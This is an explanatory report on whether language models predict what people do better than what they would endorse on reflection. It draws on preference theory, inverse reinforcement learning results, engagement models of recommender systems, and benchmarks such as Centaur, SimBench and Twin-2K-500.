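# Do language models predict what people do better than what they would endorse?

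## What people do, what they say they want, and what they would endorse

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is by and about people, so researchers and companies also use language models to predict things about people, such as which product a customer will pick, how a voter will answer a survey, or what a chatbot user wants. These predictions can be about what a person will do, or about what the person would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts. A model that predicts behavior well may still predict approval poorly, which affects how much people should trust a system that acts on its guesses about what they want.

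A woman is watching a television series at midnight on a work night. An episode ends, the app starts a countdown to the next one, and she lets it run. At dinner she had told a friend that she wanted to be asleep by eleven. The next morning she wishes the app had stopped.

Her *revealed preference* is what her actual choices suggest she wants, which at midnight is another episode. Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked, without any special reflection, which is to be asleep by eleven. Her *reflective preference*, or endorsement, is what she would choose or approve of if she had adequate information, time and self-control. What she wishes in the morning is evidence about her reflective preference, but it isn't conclusive. By then she is tired and no longer curious about the plot, which biases her judgement much as the cliffhanger did at midnight. With a clear head, she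 might decide that one late night for a finale was worth it but that five in a row would not be.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, which proposes using language models to run recommenders, the software that picks what a feed shows next. They define revealed preferences as the choices people make among the options they notice, and "considered preferences" as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many users deplore the heated tone of online argument but still engage with outrage, perhaps because they underestimate the cumulative harm, have nowhere better to go or act on impulse. The lack of options is easy to overlook. The woman could have closed the app at midnight, but nobody had offered her a way to set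 a limit at dinner, when her resolve was strong.

### Why asking is not enough

Asking people what they want is an obvious remedy, but their answers need careful handling. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence for this from psychology and economics. People favour a medical treatment when they hear its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities are identical. Their preferences shift with the wording and order of questions, and with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Hunger changes how patient they are, and so does the passage of time. People often plan to wait for the later reward while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as it gets close.

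The effect of time fits the change in the woman between dinner and midnight almost exactly, but her answer at dinner was not a reflective one. She gave it in a second, without remembering that the finale was on, and perhaps because early nights sound respectable. A stated preference can be stricter than what the person would endorse on reflection, as well as laxer. Someone who says "I should really watch less television" may look back over the week and find that the evenings spent watching it were the good ones. A model that always guesses that people would endorse the more virtuous answer will therefore get some of them wrong.

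### What counts as reflection

In the best-known account, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separates first-order desires, the things people spontaneously want, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want (Brown 2026, *Recommended Selves*). The standard example is an addict who tries to quit and fails. Brown adds a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse wanting it, so anyone who inferred her preferences from her employment record would mistake her for a committed lawyer.

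Neither of them necessarily lacks information. The addict may know everything about the drug and still act on a desire he does not endorse.

Accounts of informed preference, including the considered preferences of Lazar and colleagues, instead define what people would endorse by what they would choose under better conditions. On these accounts, the woman at midnight would endorse whatever she would choose if she knew how she would feel at nine the next morning, had a workable way to stop, and were free of the cliffhanger's pull. Nobody ever observes that choice. The word "adequate" is also vague, since someone has to decide which facts she needs. The answer can also differ from Frankfurt's. If Brown's lawyer were shown what most painters earn, she might choose the law again while still wishing that she wanted something else.

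Judgements made after deliberation have the advantage that researchers can record them and check predictions against them. Researchers give people balanced information, let them hear from others who disagree, allow them some time, and ask again. A *deliberative poll* does this with a representative group, surveying its members before and after the discussion. The method suits public questions better than personal ones, such as when to go to bed, and a confident speaker may sway people who would not have changed their minds alone.

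### Whether there is a fact to predict

Suppose the woman sits alone with a diary of her sleep, thinks about her evenings, and decides to stop at eleven. Suppose instead she talks it over with a colleague who follows the same series, remembers how much she enjoys their conversations about it, and decides the late nights are worth having. In both cases she has relevant facts and plenty of time. If different ways of reflecting lead her to different conclusions, there may be no single fact about what she would endorse for a model to predict.

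Kanwal and Tran give empirical support for this objection. They argue that people partly build their preferences while answering, rather than simply looking them up, so that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. Brown illustrates the same problem with the lawyer, whose frustration may have arisen only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. If the colleague had asked about her next case instead, she might have gone on contentedly for years.

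The usual reply is that reflection builds some preferences but can't build just any preference. Brown argues that to form desires that will lead to a happy life, a person has to understand which surroundings, company and challenges suit her, and she can't invent what suits her. So on many questions, most reasonable ways of reflecting should reach the same answer. Few addicts, for example, would endorse their addiction, however they thought about it. When different ways of reflecting lead to different answers, a good prediction gives the spread of outcomes or says that the person has no settled view.

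Researchers can also fix the procedure for reflection in advance. They can then ask what a person will say after reading two particular briefings and waiting a week, which is a factual question with a checkable answer. Choosing the briefings and the waiting time still requires a judgement about what good reflection is, and others may dispute that judgement. This seems acceptable for measuring a model's accuracy, as long as the researcher states the procedure. It is a much more serious problem when an AI system is to act on someone's behalf.

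### Endorsement as an aim of developers

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people want, and the midnight case may explain why they often take "want" to mean what people would endorse. A system that followed revealed preference would keep playing episodes, while one that followed stated preference would lock the screen at eleven, even on the night of the finale, because of a remark at dinner. Kanwal and Tran, who write about how AI changes people's values over time, make reflective endorsement one of the conditions that such changes should meet.

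Two leading developers have written related aims into public documents. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, in January 2026. It describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic calls it a crucial part of the training process. Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to weigh a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as immediate interests, and they accept reliance on the model that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, relying on the model for code is fine for someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but may not be for someone who has said they want to improve. Askell and Carlsmith also reject products that hold attention at the user's long-term expense, and want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

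OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well where their instructions run out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the new passage on reflection in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). In it, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, a user might come to regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise that. But it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

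Both companies also warn their models against deciding for themselves what somebody "really" wants. So they ask the model to predict what a person would endorse, but forbid it to treat that prediction as final. The prediction still has to be reasonably accurate, because a model can't pick the right moment to mention regret unless it can tell roughly which emails this person would regret. The companies' published aims are not evidence that their models can do this, and Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document.

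### Two kinds of model, and a way to score them

Developers build the familiar chatbots in stages. They begin with a *base model*, trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a story, it continues the story the way similar stories tend to go in its training text. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and on comparisons of responses made by people or other AI systems. Training on these comparisons makes the model more likely to give the kind of response that was preferred. The result is a *post-trained model*, which some papers call "aligned".

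Raters favour answers they approve of, so post-training may teach a model a lot about what people approve of. It may also make the model predict that people will behave in approved ways when they won't, for example that someone will stop watching a series when they will actually let the next episode play. So a result for a base model may not hold for the chatbot that developers make from it.

Scoring raises a separate problem, because people are not equally predictable on every question. Suppose a researcher puts 100 questions to someone and repeats them two weeks later, and the person gives the same answer to 80. That share, 0.80, is the person's *retest consistency*, which researchers use as a ceiling on how well anyone could predict the answers. If a model matches 68 of the original answers, its raw accuracy is 0.68, and its *normalised accuracy* is

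0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85.

The correction can remove an apparent lead for behaviour. A model might match 72% of what people do and 56% of what they endorse, a gap of 16 points. If people repeat their behaviour 90% of the time but their considered judgements only 70% of the time, the normalised accuracies are 0.72 ÷ 0.90 and 0.56 ÷ 0.70, which both equal 0.80.

A person's consistency between two sittings is only a rough ceiling on a model's accuracy, and a model can beat it. If she picks her usual option 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, and one alternative otherwise, her answers in two sittings will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts her usual option will be right 80% of the time. When the question is what she would endorse, a changed answer may also mean that she reconsidered between sittings, which is what is being studied. In that case,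 dividing the model's accuracy by her lower consistency overstates how well the model predicts.

### The question, and a different one with a similar name

This report asks whether a language model, given the same information about the same person, predicts what that person will do more accurately than what they would endorse, after correcting for how predictable each answer is. The difference between the two corrected accuracies is the *behaviour–endorsement gap*, which is positive when the model does better on behaviour. There is some reason to expect a positive gap, because people leave far more records of what they do than of what they would approve of on reflection, and because people with different values can act the same way. Post-training may reduce the gap or make it negative.

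Many papers on "stated versus revealed preferences" in language models study the models' own preferences rather than people's. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, then to choose actions in dilemmas, and checked whether the two exercises ranked 16 values in the same order. A model could produce identical rankings and still fail to predict what a person would endorse.

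On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers let it answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When they allowed those answers in the dilemmas too, agreement for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few firm choices remained. People made to choose between two options may also have no firm preference. A researcher who records such a choice as a preference will then score a model against an answer that meant very little.

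## Why good predictions of behaviour can leave endorsement unknown

Companies that want to please their customers usually have long records of what those customers did and very little about what they thought of it afterwards. So they train a program to predict their customers' behaviour and hope that its predictions match what people want. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that they often don't. They call a task an *inversion problem* when its goal depends on a state of mind, such as a preference or a judgement, but the data record only behaviour. Someone then has to infer the state of mind from the behaviour, and a program can predict the behaviour perfectly without making that inference.

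Their main example is a fictional smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. It keeps the milk stocked and occasionally orders a sample of something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has dealt with this by buying only a few small bags at a time. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them, until the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry is right that the owner will eat the Doritos, and Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the manufacturer profits only if owners enjoy the pantry in the long run, so neither bad prediction nor greed explains the problem. The best evidence of what the owner would endorse was the habit of buying small bags, which ended when the pantry took over the shopping.

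Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see out and knows only how long each pulse of sound took to come back. To turn those times into distances, she needs physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salt. Without the physics, she could not work out the distances however many pulses she sent. Clicks and purchases also need interpreting, although they look as if anyone could read them directly. More data on clicks will improve predictions of clicks, but working out what people prefer also takes some theory of how preferences turn into clicks.

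The problem also arises without temptation. Developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train their program on what radiologists said about past X-rays, although hospitals want the radiologists' expert judgement. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no program that allowed for this, and the training data typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. The program therefore learns to reproduce the readings of tired radiologists along with those of rested ones, and it scores well for doing so.

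They write that "more data alone is not a solution", meaning more data of the same kind. Data on more deliberate actions can help. People click on a headline almost automatically, but finishing the article or commenting on it takes more of a decision, so many clicks with few full readings are a reason to doubt that people value the post. A small survey can help too. Suppose it shows that pantry owners aged 50 strongly regret going beyond a few Doritos a week, but that athletes aged 18 mostly don't mind. The manufacturer can then apply that rule to owners it never surveyed. Both approaches still require someone to decide first which evidence is closer to what people really want.

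### One behaviour, many possible goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can't avoid that decision. They work in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer goals from actions. A *policy* describes what a person does in every situation. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including the person's skill, laziness and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

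We can't work out what people would endorse from their behaviour alone, for much the same reason that we can't recover two numbers from their product. Twelve is 3 × 4, but it is also −3 × −4. The woman from the previous section, who lets the next episode play at midnight, is an example. The rewards below are invented for illustration.

| Planner | Reward for playing | Reward for stopping | What she does |
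|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Plays |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Plays |
| Fixed: plays, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Plays |
| Impulsive: adds 3 to the immediate pleasure, then picks the highest | −1 | +1 | Plays |

Every row predicts the same click, but a helpful app would keep playing episodes if the rational row were true and help her stop if the impulsive row were true. If the fixed row were true, it wouldn't matter what the app did. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because the same kinds of explanation can fit her behaviour in all of them at once. A fixed planner can reproduce any behaviour whatever reward function it is paired with, so behaviour alone can't rule out any set of goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under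 which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

Opposite goals can lead to the same act even without an anti-rational planner, as a fairly ordinary example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows. Alice holds a full house at poker and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. If she wants money, she might call because hardly any hand could beat hers. If she wants Bob's affection, she might call because his confident betting makes her think he has the better cards, and she hopes to flatter him by losing a large pot. She calls in both cases, although for this hand her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

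### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When too many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether choosing the simplest pair would pick out the right one. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

They first argue that a planner and reward together can't be much simpler than the resulting policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy and takes only a few extra instructions. But the fixed planner is almost that simple, since it is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. A rational planner whose only goal is to do whatever the policy does is also about that simple. The observer can't learn anything from either explanation about what the woman wants.

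Reversing the signs also takes only a few more instructions. If wanting sleep and planning impulsively explains the woman's behaviour, so does wanting to be exhausted and planning in the opposite way.

Finally, they argue that a sensible explanation is likely to be long, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large each one is. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Separating it from what people really think the goods are worth requires an estimate of its size for each good, and probably for each person.

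That last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. A sensible explanation may be very long and still be the shortest one available, because human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like goals and a flawed planner, describing both might be the shortest way to generate everything a person does. The laws of physics are also complicated, yet a preference for simpler theories still seems to lead physicists towards them. But this objection does little to rule out the mirror image, which differs from the sensible explanation by only a few instructions. Which of the two is shorter could depend on the programming language.

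So an observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and these beliefs can't come from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, which is why they readily conclude that the woman doesn't want to be tired at work.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument about a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. He thinks it is still an open problem how such a system could extract even a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. A perfect model of someone's behaviour will only reproduce it, errors included. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of human mistakes that separates the behaviour to keep from the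 behaviour to discard. Developers can't improve a model of mistakes by checking its predictions against data, because a model that treats a mistake as a preference may predict just as well. A crude model of mistakes is good enough for a narrow task such as driving across town, but nobody has a good enough one for designing a city or running a company.

Christiano also expects ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good predictions of behaviour, whether or not anyone works on the harder problem of working out what people would endorse. If he is right, the gap between how well models predict behaviour and how well they predict endorsement could widen as they improve.

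Christiano's table would avoid part of this problem because it would include what the woman says after a week of thinking about her evenings. A system could look up that entry without needing a model of mistakes, but it would still make a normative assumption by treating that week as the right way to reflect. So neither argument shows that a model must be bad at predicting endorsement, but real data sets contain very few entries of this kind.

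### Longer sessions, smaller benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse what happens when a platform infers users' preferences directly from their behaviour. The platform's goal is to make users happy, but it observes only how long they stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user watching a stream of short videos. After each one, her impulsive side reacts first. With probability *p*, the video has drawn her in, a quality they call *moreishness*, and she goes straight on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, her deliberate side decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each video is worth *v* to her on average, and after each one she remains interested with probability *q*. With every video she also gives up *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Only the deliberate side's gains and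 losses count as her benefit in the model.

A session therefore has two phases. She is interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) videos and gains *v* − *W* from each. Impulse then carries her through another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, which bring her nothing and cost *W* each. This gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average considered benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

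Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose the platform makes its videos steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session length | Average considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 videos | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 videos | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, engagement nearly doubles while her benefit falls by four-fifths. Once *p* passes 5/6, a visit would leave her worse off. She foresees this when she deliberates, so she stops opening the app. The platform sees a series of changes increase her engagement, and then she suddenly quits.

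Now suppose the platform makes better videos instead. It leaves *p* at 0, and she stays interested longer because *q* rises to 8/9. Her average session again lasts 9 videos, but her benefit is 9 rather than 1. A platform that records only session length can't tell these two cases apart, however many sessions it records.

Moreish videos aren't always bad for her, since people often enjoy what grabs them. If a video's value rises with its moreishness, for example as *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, her benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 and then drops to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8, while session length keeps rising. Engagement is a good guide to her benefit up to the peak and a bad one after it, and session lengths alone don't show where the peak is.

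The model is intentionally simple. It assumes that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them, but people who reinstall an app every few weeks evidently don't. In the model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app at all, so whether someone returns the next month may be better evidence of what they endorse than the length of a single visit. Researchers can also ask users directly and compare the answers with their clicks, as in an audit of Twitter's feed.

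### Building the mistake into the inference

Observers who need assumptions about how people go wrong can try to write good ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) starts with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Most inference programs treat departures from rational choice as random noise. Smoking every day is too regular to look like noise, so such a program infers that the smoker wants to smoke.

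Evans and colleagues replace the noise with hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. As a result, someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days switches to the immediate $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

The test case is a simulated diner walking across a small map to find a meal. A diner who doesn't foresee their own weakness takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A diner who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Someone who liked donuts best would have no reason to take this detour. The program weighs many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience by how well each explains the diner's path. In one test the diner eats at the donut shop on two of three occasions, and the program still gives a probability of 0.59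 that they prefer the café. A program that doesn't model this weakness infers that they prefer donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed similar paths to 120 people, who had already seen evidence that the diner liked the café, the participants also favoured explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gets a similar result from a model with two systems. A dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. Under her deliberate system, the smoothie is worth 1 and the donut −1, but resisting the donut takes effort, which lowers the smoothie's value by, say, 3. That leaves the smoothie at −2, below the donut, so she eats the donut. Peysakhovich shows that an observer who assumes such people are rational can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that leave them worse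 off, while one who assumes the two systems can recover the goals from the same kind of data.

These programs don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they rely on a normative assumption that their designers put in. Peysakhovich assumes that the deliberate side's goals are the person's true ones. Someone who thinks the dieter is too hard on herself would reject that assumption, and no record of her meals could prove them wrong.

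Even a correct model of the bias may not be enough to recover a person's preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that an observer generally can't learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's preferences to work out the best course of action for them. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts the future and has unlimited observations of their behaviour.

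It is hard to define what is "best" for someone whose preferences change over time. Suppose a person values buying a gym membership now at −1, exercising one step later at −16, and the benefit one step after that at 30. They discount each value by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An adviser has to choose between the person's earlier and later preferences, and the discounting formula doesn't determine which to follow.

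A partial correction can still be useful. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of search engines. People click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking, and engineers used the measurements to improve rankings, long before anyone could infer everything a searcher had in mind.

### What people write about themselves

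The arguments so far start from a record of actions, but language models are also trained on text in which people discuss what they and others want. People write that they wish they had quit smoking years ago, ask strangers how to stop watching television at midnight, and argue over whether a friend really wants the job she is chasing. Such text is full of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must bring. A model trained to predict it may learn the shared judgement that most people who regret a habit mean it.

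*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines this knowledge with the approach of Evans and colleagues. A language model proposes what a simulated diner might prefer and how a diner with each preference would probably act. The program compares these predictions with where the diner goes. The designers no longer have to write every hypothesis by hand.

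*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that the knowledge is useful. It addresses a basic form of the inversion problem, in which any two options differ in hundreds of ways and a program can't tell which difference mattered. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and probably doesn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The Deep Value Benchmark tests language models themselves for a similar confusion. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into ten themes, such as emotional depth for films or social harmony for moral dilemmas. They then predicted each participant's choices from those themes alone. Although each participant had made only 20 choices, the themes raised accuracy on choices the program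 hadn't seen by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten dimensions picked at random.

So language models do capture something about why people choose, and this improves their predictions. But they were still predicting choices, and participants in the film study chose which film they would rather watch "right now", which is close to the choice the app offers at midnight. Another part of the same study suggests that predicting people's choices is different from describing their tastes in a way they accept. Some participants saw the program's guesses about their tastes in words and could delete the ones they rejected. For films, these corrections didn't improve predictions (the change was −0.7 points, which could easily be chance), but participants clearly preferred the corrected summary. Approving a summary on the spot isn't reflective endorsement, but it is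 a small sign that the two kinds of accuracy can differ.

Text is also biased evidence of what people would endorse. Writing is itself a behaviour, usually meant for an audience, and someone who enjoyed an evening on the sofa has little reason to post about it. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A model that learned only from the lists would make the opposite mistake from the smart pantry's and predict that everybody would endorse watching highbrow films. Morewedge and colleagues also warn that people often can't explain their own preferences. They know that those nachos are better but not why they think so, so the reasons they write down may not be the real ones. The paper includes chatbots among the systems that learn from biased human behaviour.

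Text also doesn't contain a single set of assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A language model trained on such text can probably predict what various groups would say about the woman's late nights, but it would still need some basis for applying one group's view to her.

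The largest gap in the reply from text seems to be that general knowledge about people doesn't show what a particular person would endorse. Morewedge and colleagues note that most smokers want to quit, and a language model will certainly have learned this. If it predicts that every smoker would endorse quitting, it will be right about most of them but wrong about those who are content to smoke, whose daily records may look the same. To tell the two groups apart, it has to connect general knowledge to details about one person, which earlier models did unreliably. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found that only the model's inferences about beliefs carried over reliably between two scenarios with the same structure. Examples of individuals who made a choice, thought it over properly and then recorded what they concluded would also help, but people seldom write all of that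 down in one place.

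## Benchmarks that test predictions of choices and survey answers

Researchers have far better records of what people choose and what they tell surveys than of what they would endorse on reflection. Since 2024, they have turned many of the choice and survey records into benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. These benchmarks don't test predictions of what people would endorse on reflection, but some suggest that behaviour is harder for models to predict than stated opinion, which the theory would not lead us to expect.

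### Choices in psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They used Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made over ten million choices. Some participants gambled on slot machines with unknown payouts, while others memorised items, learned categories or planned several moves ahead. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions and every choice in order. They then *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by training it further on these transcripts, and held back a tenth of the participants' sessions for testing.

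They scored the resulting model, Centaur, by how much probability it gave to the choice each person made. The table converts their average scores into typical probabilities. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists designed for one type of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
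| New story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| New structure (three slot machines) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| New subject (logical reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.15 | none available |

On familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one, though its lead was modest. Its predictions also stayed accurate when the task changed. Psych-101 contained gambles on two slot machines but none on exactly three, and with three machines the specialised model's predictions, unlike Centaur's, became much worse.

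A larger follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), supports the result. It uses a successor data set, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Centaur fitted people's responses on tasks outside its training data better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, whereas developers' ordinary post-training made models fit worse. Binz and colleagues also gave a range of other models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. This barely changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. In these experiments, a description of the person seems to add almost nothing to what models can predict from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

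Behavioural data also help predict moves in strategic games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built simulated players using human data from a few "seed" games, then had them predict people's opening moves in 1,500 new games. On average, the simulated players predicted better than both standard game theory and off-the-shelf AI players without the human data.

Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reply that Centaur was trained to match people's responses, so its accuracy is unsurprising and doesn't show that it reaches its answers the way people do. They gave other language models information about the structure of one planning task, without training them on it, and these models came close to Centaur's fit. In some comparisons the difference was not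 statistically significant.

The objection hardly matters for predicting a participant's next choice, but it matters more for predicting what participants would endorse. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a model could predict every choice in Psych-101 and still provide no information about which choices the participants would take back.

### How groups divide

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) puts 20 data sets, with participants from more than 130 countries, into one multiple-choice format. For each question, a model predicts what share of a group picks each option, and the score measures how much better the prediction is than guessing equal shares.

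Suppose 80% of people say they would flip a switch to divert a runaway train and 20% say they would not. Guessing equal shares is 30 points off. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is 10 points off, so it has removed two-thirds of the error and scores about 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the prediction is worse than guessing equal shares. Hu and colleagues divide by the average error from guessing equal shares across the whole data set, because on questions where people split evenly that error is zero and can't be divided by.

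The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.46. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to predict the answers people give by instinct.

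These models date from 2025 or earlier, so 40.80 is unlikely to be the limit today. Across eight models Hu and colleagues compared, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, and newer models are much stronger in knowledge and reasoning.

Hu and colleagues found a trade-off between training a model to follow instructions and simulating diverse opinions, and more knowledge may not remove it. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased (a correlation of −0.94). Above about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), tuning made predictions worse.

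Their explanation is that a base model learns to spread its predictions over everything people might write, while tuning rewards it for finding one good answer. If a town splits 55 to 45 over a new road, a tuned model is more likely than a base model to put too much weight on one side. Tuning still helped overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by narrowing the range of answers.

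Centaur scored only 8.54 here, about half the 16.56 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. Predicting how a group will divide is a different skill from predicting the next choice of someone whose earlier choices are known.

The models did best on opinion surveys and worse on risky gambles and moral dilemmas, which Hu and colleagues take as large-scale evidence of a "value-action gap". The data don't fully support that term, because participants in the dilemmas only said what they would do about the train, and their answers may be closer to what they approve of than to what they would actually do. The models also did poorly on some questions that people answered about themselves. On questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a baseline that gave every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues connect this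 to safety training, which may keep a model from imitating people with disreputable views.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives one real person's answers or interview and responds as that person. Firms already sell simulated respondents to market researchers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public data set for testing digital twins. They paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions about their personality, politics, finances and reasoning, which took each person about two and a half hours. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, were given most of a person's answers and predicted the rest. The held-back questions came from 16 classic experiments on judgement and a study of whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Toubia and colleagues later asked the participants these questions again.

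The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, against 81.72% for the participants' own second answers, so their normalised accuracy was about 0.88. This ratio makes the twins look closer to the participants' own consistency than they were, because the accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses and random guessing scores 59.17%. The twins covered only about 56% of the distance between random guessing and the participants' own consistency.

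Many of the twins' mistakes came from giving the more rational or accurate answer more often than participants did. In one question, a flu kills 10% of the people it affects, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. In a betting task, every twin chose the strategy that wins most often, while only about 30% of participants did. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, participants skewed their answers towards a number they had just seen, whereas 98.8% of twins correctly answered 54.

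These are examples of *normative bias*, a model's tendency to predict approved or rational behaviour when people behave otherwise. The twins didn't always show it. Like the participants, they were more willing to drive to another shop for a discount when it was a larger share of the price. Toubia and colleagues leave open whether twins are better seen as "improved" humans or as copies that include people's errors.

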